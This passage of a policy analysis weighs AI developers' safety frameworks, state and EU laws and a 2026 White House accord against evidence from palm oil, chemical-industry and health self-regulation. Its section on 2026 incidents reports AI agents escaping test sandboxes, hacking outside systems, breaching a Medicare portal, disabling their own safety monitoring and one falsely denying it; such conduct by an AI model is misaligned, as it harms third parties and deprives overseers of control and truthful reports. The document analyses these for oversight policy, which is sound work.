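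California's law now requires a large developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new model. That would settle the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro's report, at least for a release that counts as deployment under the law. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within a day if people are in imminent danger, and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The state sets these minimums, but they cover only disclosure. The law doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so a company that sets a very high threshold and obeys it has complied.

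The law also does not require an independent audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A company's framework has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the company still chooses them. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more. Outside complaints to the Fair Labor Association revealed problems that auditors had missed, but most came from places with experienced campaigners, and none came from Vietnam. AI developers' employees are few, well informed and often worried about AI risks themselves, so they could be better placed to complain than most garment workers were.

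Both state laws apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue, and far less for the largest companies. A developer that would lose a great deal by delaying a release might choose to pay the fine instead, although fines for several violations, bad publicity and the risk of stricter laws would make that choice less attractive.

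New York nearly set a legal limit on how dangerous a released model could be. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. "Unreasonable" was vague, but a court, not the developer, would have decided what it meant. The new office inside the state's financial regulator will at least have the job of reading what companies file.

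The EU goes furthest in enforcing safety requirements. Companies that make the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they signed the Code, and following a framework does not protect a company if the European Commission finds its measures inadequate. The standard is still qualitative, and nobody has set an acceptable probability of disaster. But the Commission can make its own judgment, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

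The Commission's powers also change who checks compliance. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also fine a developer for supplying false information. Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's report because METR was working at its invitation, but a developer has no comparable right to decide what the Commission may read. The public may still learn no more than before, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

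## Whether companies acted differently because of it

A regulator with full access to a developer could confirm that the developer had kept its promises and still not know whether the promises changed its conduct. A company can comply with a rule by doing what it already did, or what it would have done anyway for other reasons. To estimate a standard's additional effect, someone has to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the standard.

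In Indonesia's palm oil industry, most plantations linked to a no-deforestation pledge complied with it, but the pledges had little additional effect. In the early 2010s companies began to promise that they would not produce or buy palm oil from newly cleared forest. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) identified the plantations linked to these companies and used satellite data to measure how much forest they cleared. Between 2018 and 2020, these plantations lost only about 0.5 per cent of their forest a year to oil palm, so most were complying. But plantations without a pledge had reduced their clearing almost as much.

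### Three comparisons and how they mislead

These are the average annual rates of clearing for oil palm, with plantations grouped by whether the company that owned their mill had made a pledge:

| Period | No pledge | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012, before companies carried out the pledges | 7.12% | 7.10% |
| 2018–2020, when all the pledges were in operation | 0.62% | 0.48% |
| Change, in percentage points | −6.50 | −6.63 |

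A before-and-after comparison uses only the right-hand column, where clearing fell by 93 per cent. This makes the pledges look very successful, but the fall may also reflect other things that changed in those years. Self-selection makes the problem worse because companies choose when to sign. They may sign when the harmful activity is becoming less profitable, or after an unusually bad year, when the next year would have been better anyway.

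Comparing members with non-members uses only the middle row. By that comparison, plantations with a pledge still cleared 23 per cent less. But companies choose whether to sign. Clean companies may join because they would have to change little, and dirty ones because they need the reputation, so the comparison can make a standard look more effective than it is or make it look useless.

A matched comparison pairs each member with a non-member of similar size, location and history. This removes differences that researchers can measure, but not those they can't, such as how much managers care about forests. Researchers often combine it with a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. In the palm oil data, the result is 0.12 percentage points. The calculation works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount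 without the pledge, and their earlier trends were similar enough to make that believable. Matching the plantations first didn't change the result.

Stigler and colleagues think clearing fell everywhere because little forest was left, palm oil prices were low, and the government had restricted new plantations. By 2012 forest covered about a tenth of the land in both groups.

Their conclusion that the pledges had no additional effect is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The standard error is 0.67 points, so the data can't rule out a real reduction of one percentage point a year, which would be large compared with the 0.48 per cent that remained. The pledges may also have influenced growers they didn't cover who feared losing future buyers, in which case the comparison would understate their effect. A pledge that changes little when prices are low might matter much more when they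 rise, which is why the researchers don't want companies to abandon theirs.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a closer parallel to AI, because its trade association wrote the rules itself. The American Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no pollution limits, and each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One board member said the approach relied on persuasion with no force behind it.

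King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members.

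That second finding is shaky. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. They could say with more confidence that they found no sign of a benefit. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before. Non-members did improve faster, and King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme directed outside pressure towards them.

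Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without otherwise changing that plant's emissions. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

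The exact size of the published estimate, a 15.1 per cent increase in pollution intensity, is uncertain. An earlier draft of the study, with a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in several. The method also assumes that a company doesn't apply what it learns about cutting pollution at one plant to its others. Neither the draft nor the published study found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

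The same two economists also studied accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. They estimated a fall of 85.9 per cent for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes. A matched comparison gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

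So one programme, with the same members and no penalties, seems to have reduced accidents but either had no effect on pollution or made it worse. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and can kill its own staff, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Self-regulation may work best where companies already want the result and mainly need to learn how to get it. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing the theft of their models, but a weaker interest in preventing harm to strangers.

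Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect of certification on emissions. If a standard requires a waste-reduction programme but doesn't limit waste, a company can pass an audit without reducing its waste much. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

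### Certified plantations and farms

Certification has done better in some forests. In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2018) studied plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil between 2001 and 2015. About 97 per cent of the clearing on certified plantations happened before they applied for certification, so total losses are a misleading measure of the scheme's effect. Certified plantations lost 84 per cent of the forest they had in 2000, compared with 38 per cent for uncertified ones. The certified plantations were mostly older, and some owners may have cleared land early to get ahead of stricter rules.

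Carlson and colleagues compared certified plantations with uncertified ones that had similar histories, and estimated that certification reduced deforestation by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 per cent a year. In Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, the reduction was 40 per cent. The effect held up under most of the alternative methods they tried. But they found no effect on the clearing of peatland forest, and no reliable evidence of an effect on fires.

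The scheme also covered little of the remaining forest. In 2015, Indonesia's oil palm plantations still contained more than 38,000 square kilometres of forest, and certified plantations held less than 1 per cent of it. The reduction in deforestation amounted to about 21 square kilometres by then. A standard can therefore change its members' conduct substantially and barely affect the larger problem if the companies that could still do the most harm do not join.

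*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared villages in Kalimantan logging concessions certified under the Forest Stewardship Council with matched villages in uncertified ones. Between 2000 and 2008 certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31 per cent. It had no significant effect on fires, and it increased the number or size of small gaps in the forest.

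The evidence on people's incomes is weaker. *Effects of certification schemes for agricultural production on socio-economic outcomes* (Oya, Schaefer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 43 quantitative studies from low- and middle-income countries. Certified farmers got better prices and earned more from their produce, but their households' total income was no higher. Perhaps certified crops took time away from other work, though the review offers no firm explanation. Workers' wages did not seem to benefit either, and a summary of the review describes average wages as no different or slightly lower. None of the studies was a randomised trial, many had a high risk of bias, and relatively few looked at hired workers. The review therefore shows at most that higher crop prices don't guarantee higher incomes for farmers and workers.

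### Pledges that companies had already kept

All these studies needed a comparison group of companies outside the standard. England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the government launched in 2011, had no obvious comparison group because organisations across the country could join. Food companies, retailers, drinks firms and others chose from a list of pledges, such as cutting salt or labelling alcohol, and published plans for carrying them out.

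Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, read the plans and judged whether each action looked like a result of the Public Health Responsibility Deal. A promise to add 10 per cent more vegetables to a company's dishes by a certain date would count as a likely effect, but a statement that the company had been cutting calories for years would not. In a companion study, *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, the same team applied the method to alcohol.

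| Pledges | Actions listed | Likely due to the Deal | Possibly due to the Deal | Already done or under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 312 | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Alcohol | 432 | 11% | 24% | 65% |

Nearly half the companies that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers attributed none of those plans to the Deal. Britain had been reducing salt since the early 2000s through voluntary agreements and public campaigns, and average intake had fallen by 16 per cent. Those efforts may well have had an effect that could now be credited to the Deal. Drinks companies had likewise agreed in 2007 to most of the labelling.

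The best result came from a pledge to reduce the amount of alcohol on sale. The researchers judged that the Deal had probably caused 36 per cent of the actions companies took under this pledge and had possibly caused 43 per cent, although companies more often launched weaker drinks than reduced the alcohol in existing ones. Susan Jebb, who chaired the Deal's food network, welcomed the evaluation of the food pledges and told Just Food that a "huge amount" had been done.

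These percentages are judgments about what companies wrote, and others might read the plans differently. The researchers took the plans at face value, which probably made the Deal look more effective than it was. Still, their method needs only a dated promise, evidence of what the company was doing beforehand and a willingness to mark some cases as uncertain.

### When AI developers gave something up

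There are too few frontier AI developers to test statistically whether safety commitments changed their behavior, and most of the leading ones have made similar promises. Those without a published framework, such as DeepSeek, differ from the rest in many other ways. An outsider can instead list the occasions when a developer gave something up for safety and check whether its written commitment required it to.

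| Occasion | Did the developer's own text require it? | Additional effect of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI switch on stronger biological safeguards, 2025 | Largely yes | Likely |
| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | For biology, probably; for cyberattacks, no | Possible |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, September 2026 | Not clearly | Possible |
| Anthropic stops general release of new frontier models, November 2026 | Depends on the misuse it fears | Possible |
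| Anthropic delays its next large training run, November 2026 | Apparently not | Doubtful |

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added in 2025 are the best evidence that frameworks change conduct. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters to stop it from helping with weapons and tighter protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its threshold, but its policy called for the safeguards unless the company could rule that out. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" for biological risk. Such filters have drawbacks, since they use computing power and sometimes turn away legitimate researchers. Both companies had published their thresholds before releasing these models, so it is harder to argue that they wrote the rules to fit decisions they had already made. They might still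 have added filters without a framework, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, went on general sale, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it can explain only the biological part of the restriction. Its separate framework under California's law may explain some of the rest. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to offer specialists a product that others can't buy.

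OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause was costly because idle training clusters are very expensive. But OpenAI's framework ties its duties during training mainly to the "Critical" level, and the company attributed the pause to a containment failure. The framework may have had more to do with a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August, when its models were approaching or reaching that level.

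On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Whether its policy required this depends on whether the filters are mainly meant to stop biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The training delay is harder to attribute to the text of Anthropic's policy. Since February, Anthropic has promised to delay only under two conditions, both of which depend on its rivals. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic did not cite either condition as the reason. The company announced no comparable delay while its policy still contained the promise to pause. That promise may have made Anthropic prepare its safeguards in time, so that no pause was needed. Another possibility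 is that the text matters less than what the company's leaders, its staff and governments want at the time. The framework could still have influenced the decision without requiring it, because Anthropic had declared only three weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### How much a six-week delay achieves

Even a genuine sacrifice may reduce the danger only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay.

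Any estimate of how long Anthropic's delay would postpone the dangerous capability requires assumptions about how much progress depends on the largest training runs, what Anthropic does with its computing power in the meantime, and whether its rivals also slow down. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so much of its progress need not stop, and a competitor could reach the capability first. The postponement could be considerably longer if other leading developers joined the delay.

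The estimate also measures only time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security, the delay would be worth much more than three days. In January, an outsider should therefore ask what the company improved, as well as whether it waited.

The result resembles the one for certified palm oil, where members changed their conduct but most of the remaining forest was elsewhere. One company's restraint matters more if it gives other companies the confidence to follow or legislators a rule to copy, but the forecasters' figure for the training delay would not show whether it does either.

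### What the 2026 incidents add

Companies made these sacrifices but also had a series of failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done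 so.

Both companies had published safety frameworks well before these incidents, so the frameworks evidently did not prevent them. They may still have prevented others, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them. The number of disclosed incidents also depends on how willing a company is to disclose them. King and Lenox had the same worry about Responsible Care, whose members might have seemed to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

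The incidents are stronger evidence of where the frameworks were too narrow. Many of their duties applied at release or at high levels of danger, which is too late for an agent that escapes during a test. The order of events suggests that failures changed OpenAI's conduct more than its existing framework did. The company disconnected its frontier training from the live internet after a model had gained access, and it proposed safety documentation for training runs after the Hugging Face incident.

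Anthropic has some evidence of improvement since then. In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Better training methods or fear of another embarrassing escape could explain the fall as well as a commitment could, which is a common weakness of before-and-after comparisons. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, so it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one.

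Developers could make it much easier to judge whether their safety frameworks change what they do. Before testing a new model, a company could give an outside evaluator its planned release date and safeguards, then later publish what the framework had made it change. If the framework never changed a plan over several releases, it might still usefully describe what the company does, but there would be little reason to think it restrained the company.

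## Combining the checks, with the White House accord as the example

The six checks on a standard give different kinds of answers, so it is more useful to report three separate findings than to combine the answers into one score. The findings are whether the standard is narrow, whether it is weak, and whether the industry captured it. Each needs its own evidence and level of confidence.

### From six answers to three findings

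A reader can be highly confident that a standard is narrow, because anyone can compare its text with an outside list of harms. Confidence that it is weak is often a little lower, since careful readers may disagree about how much a word like "robust" requires. A finding of capture has to pass Carpenter and Moss's test, and the usual result is "not shown", which does not rule out capture.

The checks on verification and conduct show how far anyone should rely on the standard. Failing them can make even a demanding standard unreliable, and passing them doesn't make up for weak requirements.

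Averaging goes wrong because the faults compound. Suppose that a standard covers half the dangerous models, that it would stop nine in ten of those if companies obeyed it, and that they obey it two times out of three because nobody checks. The average of those figures is 69 per cent, but the standard would stop only 30 per cent of the dangerous models. A strict threshold that nobody verifies works only to the extent that the company is honest, which an outsider can't measure. Nobody has real figures like these, so an outsider should name the fault that does the most damage instead of calculating a score.

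Another reason to leave capture out of any total is that it describes how a text came about, not how well it protects people. The brands' Alliance in Bangladesh would have lost marks for giving unions no seats, even though its factories reported fixing about as many hazards as those under the rival agreement with unions.

Missing answers also distort an average. Counting them as zero lowers a new standard's score just because it is new, while leaving them out makes the standard look better than it is.

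### What the accord asks of the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is new and short, and several of its parts don't exist yet. Its text fills one page, with the signatures on a second. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (Later White House statements list SpaceX, which now owns xAI.)

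The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four layers of controls and auditing:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
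2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On future laws, NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes the text as saying only that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Mascellino notes that the companies committed themselves to the four layers whether or not the steps become law.

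The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then announced these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

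The wording of the last item, taken from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, makes the board review a weaker commitment than the other items. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. One vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

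Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both joined the first White House commitments in 2023 and both have published frontier safety frameworks. The six signatories are half of the twelve companies in METR's survey of such frameworks. No Chinese or European developer signed. This is unsurprising for a document that an American president signed at the White House, but it means the accord does not cover many of the models that anyone can download.

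### The six checks applied

| Check | Evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and who could block it? | The president and six companies signed, and no campaign group did | Who drafted the words cannot yet be known |
| What does it cover? | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access, at six companies | Fairly narrow |
| How demanding is it? | It sets no capability threshold and no duty to hold back a model | Weak |
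| How has it changed? | The companies added dates after nine weeks, one of them only an aim | Slightly stronger |
| Who checks, and what follows a breach? | Each company hires its own auditor, and the text states no penalty | Poor on paper; the quality of the audits cannot yet be known |
| Did companies act differently? | Some signatories already took some of these steps | Cannot yet be known |

We can be highly confident that the accord is weak, at least as currently written. Its main fault is the phrase "as intended", which defines both the internal team's job and the auditor's. The company decides what it intends, so if it designs a monitor to catch half of a model's attempts to break out, and the monitor does, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended.

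One clause is much firmer because it requires a result rather than a procedure. Companies must ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An outsider who learns of such a break-in can conclude that the company fell short without knowing anything about its controls. The clause also addresses a problem the signatories already have, since three of them had disclosed incidents of roughly this kind in the months before they signed.

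The accord also appears narrow, though confidence in this judgment is only moderate. Of the seven harms on the earlier list for company frameworks, it names chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it covers part of loss of control. It doesn't name nuclear and radiological weapons, automated AI research, manipulation or large-scale discrimination. The word "like" leaves the accord's list open, so the companies could add these harms without changing the text. The accord also applies during training, which many frameworks cover poorly.

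The evidence does not show that the industry captured the accord. Basu calls the accord "deliberately light-touch", which is what Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had argued for in August. But the industry was divided, since the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly asked for more supervision than the accord provides. The administration also had its own reasons for a light text. Trump promised on the morning of the signing that he would never stifle the technology.

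OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A gift like that may buy access, but it doesn't settle the question. It doesn't show what Brockman asked for, and OpenAI's public position was stricter than the text he signed.

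The accord's result on the enforcement check is uncertain. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. But Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair of the task force, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which has long brought cases against companies for breaking their published privacy promises. The commission might be able to treat a broken safety promise as deception too, but this is untested, and it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a vague promise.

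The task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders then told companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated", but it is still unclear what they would do to a company that notified them late.

### The case for the accord and the case against

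Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", and praised the companies for policing themselves. Zuckerberg said the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies earn trust through safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes better safety methods.

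A better argument for the accord, which its supporters have mostly not made, is that it got six companies to promise an outside auditor by the end of 2026. It did so within weeks of the incidents that alarmed people, without waiting for Congress. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from the state's AI law, and even that requirement would not have taken effect until 2030.

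The critics mostly object to self-policing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences will grow as models improve. OpenAI's record gives this objection some force. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the leading developers already had controls of the kind the accord recommends, and that the model behind the Hugging Face breach got past one designed to isolate it from the web. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people at OpenAI saw the danger but lacked the power to make anyone act. The accord tells companies to "empower" an internal team but doesn't say whether that team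 can stop a training run.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, saying that the "only way" to reduce the harm is legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. That claim is too strong, as the record of the American nuclear utilities' own institute suggests. But the utilities had a regulator that could close a plant, and no one has that role under the accord, so Pascal is probably right about what the accord lacks.

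The signatories disagree about whether the accord is enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as sufficient and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". This difference matters more than most of the wording, because an accord that leads to a law could do far more good than its text suggests, while one that makes Congress less likely to legislate could leave the public worse off than no accord. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

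### How a verdict goes wrong

A company's silence shows that it missed a commitment only if it had promised an announcement. The companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but they did not promise to name them. If Nvidia has named no auditors by 1 January, it may still have kept its word, so the table should say "cannot yet be known". The companies did agree to announce the roadmap, so a company that has announced nothing by the deadline has missed it.

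It is also unfair to hold a first version to the level of a mature standard. Nuclear inspectors and airline safety teams had decades of accident data, and the accord is ten weeks old. Comparing it with other first versions is fairer, but a first version can still be enforceable. The agreement between clothing brands and unions in Bangladesh came about three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse, and it let the unions take a brand to binding arbitration. A new standard can reasonably lack good measurements, but setting out who may complain and what happens next doesn't require science.

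The choice of benchmark can decide how the accord is judged. The one-page text would score close to zero on most of the 65 criteria that SaferAI used for company frameworks, but almost any text is progress compared with no federal agreement. Critics will be drawn to the first comparison and the administration to the second. The 2024 Seoul commitments are a better benchmark because all six companies had already endorsed them. Compared with those commitments, the accord is laxer on dangerous models, since the Seoul text requires thresholds and a halt if a company can't stay below them. The accord is firmer on outside assessment, which companies need to consider only "as appropriate" under the Seoul text, and it gives the board a defined job. The accord doesn't mention thresholds, but the companies' Seoul promises on them still stand.

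The companies should have their minimum standards in February. These could run to dozens of pages, and a reader may easily make the last mistake and take the detail for strictness. A quick check is to look for something a company would like to do that the standard forbids. For instance, would it have made OpenAI disconnect its frontier training from the live internet before a model got out? If nobody can find a single plan that the standard would have changed, its length doesn't make it strict.

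### Facts due in early 2027

| When | What to look for | Better verdict if | Worse verdict if |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 31 December | The auditors' identity and terms | They can publish, and the company can't dismiss them for bad news | They already sell the company other services, or report only to its managers |
| After 31 December | The roadmaps | They give dates and results that an outsider could check | They list processes, or a company announces none |
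| After 31 January | The minimum standards | All six companies share a level of danger at which they stop | Each company writes its own, or the standards stay private |
| After 31 January | The board reviews | A committee reports a failure and what the company did about it | The meetings slip, or every company reports full compliance without evidence |
| About 12 February | The end of the task force's 120 days | It proposes turning the four layers into law | It declares that the accord is enough |

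The minimum standards matter most because they could overturn the finding that the accord is weak. According to the White House statement, the signatories will have "minimum internal standards", which could mean one shared set or six separate ones. A shared set with a stopping point would make the accord considerably stricter than it looks today. If the standards are separate, the finding would stand, probably with more confidence.

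The auditors' terms would mainly change the answer on verification. The accord asks for an "independent" auditor or evaluator, while the December statement, as quoted by Reuters, asks for an "external" one. An external firm can still depend on the company it audits for most of its income, as factory certifiers did. The auditors also need a standard to audit against. Deutscher mentions one candidate, a framework for AI audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. If the audited companies helped to write the standard, an outsider would have to return to the check on authorship. The same would be true of a standard from the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

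Whether the accord changed anyone's conduct will take the longest to determine. An outsider can prepare by listing, before the December deadline, which auditors, safety teams and board committees each company already had. Anthropic was already working with METR, so hiring METR again would show little additional effect, while a company hiring its first outside auditor would show more. Even that change couldn't be credited to the accord alone, because New York's AI law comes into force in January 2027.

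There is no deadline for the evidence on capture. If the drafts are published, they could move the finding towards capture by showing that a company had a stopping rule removed for its own benefit. They could also move it away from capture by showing that the White House wrote the light version before the executives arrived for lunch.
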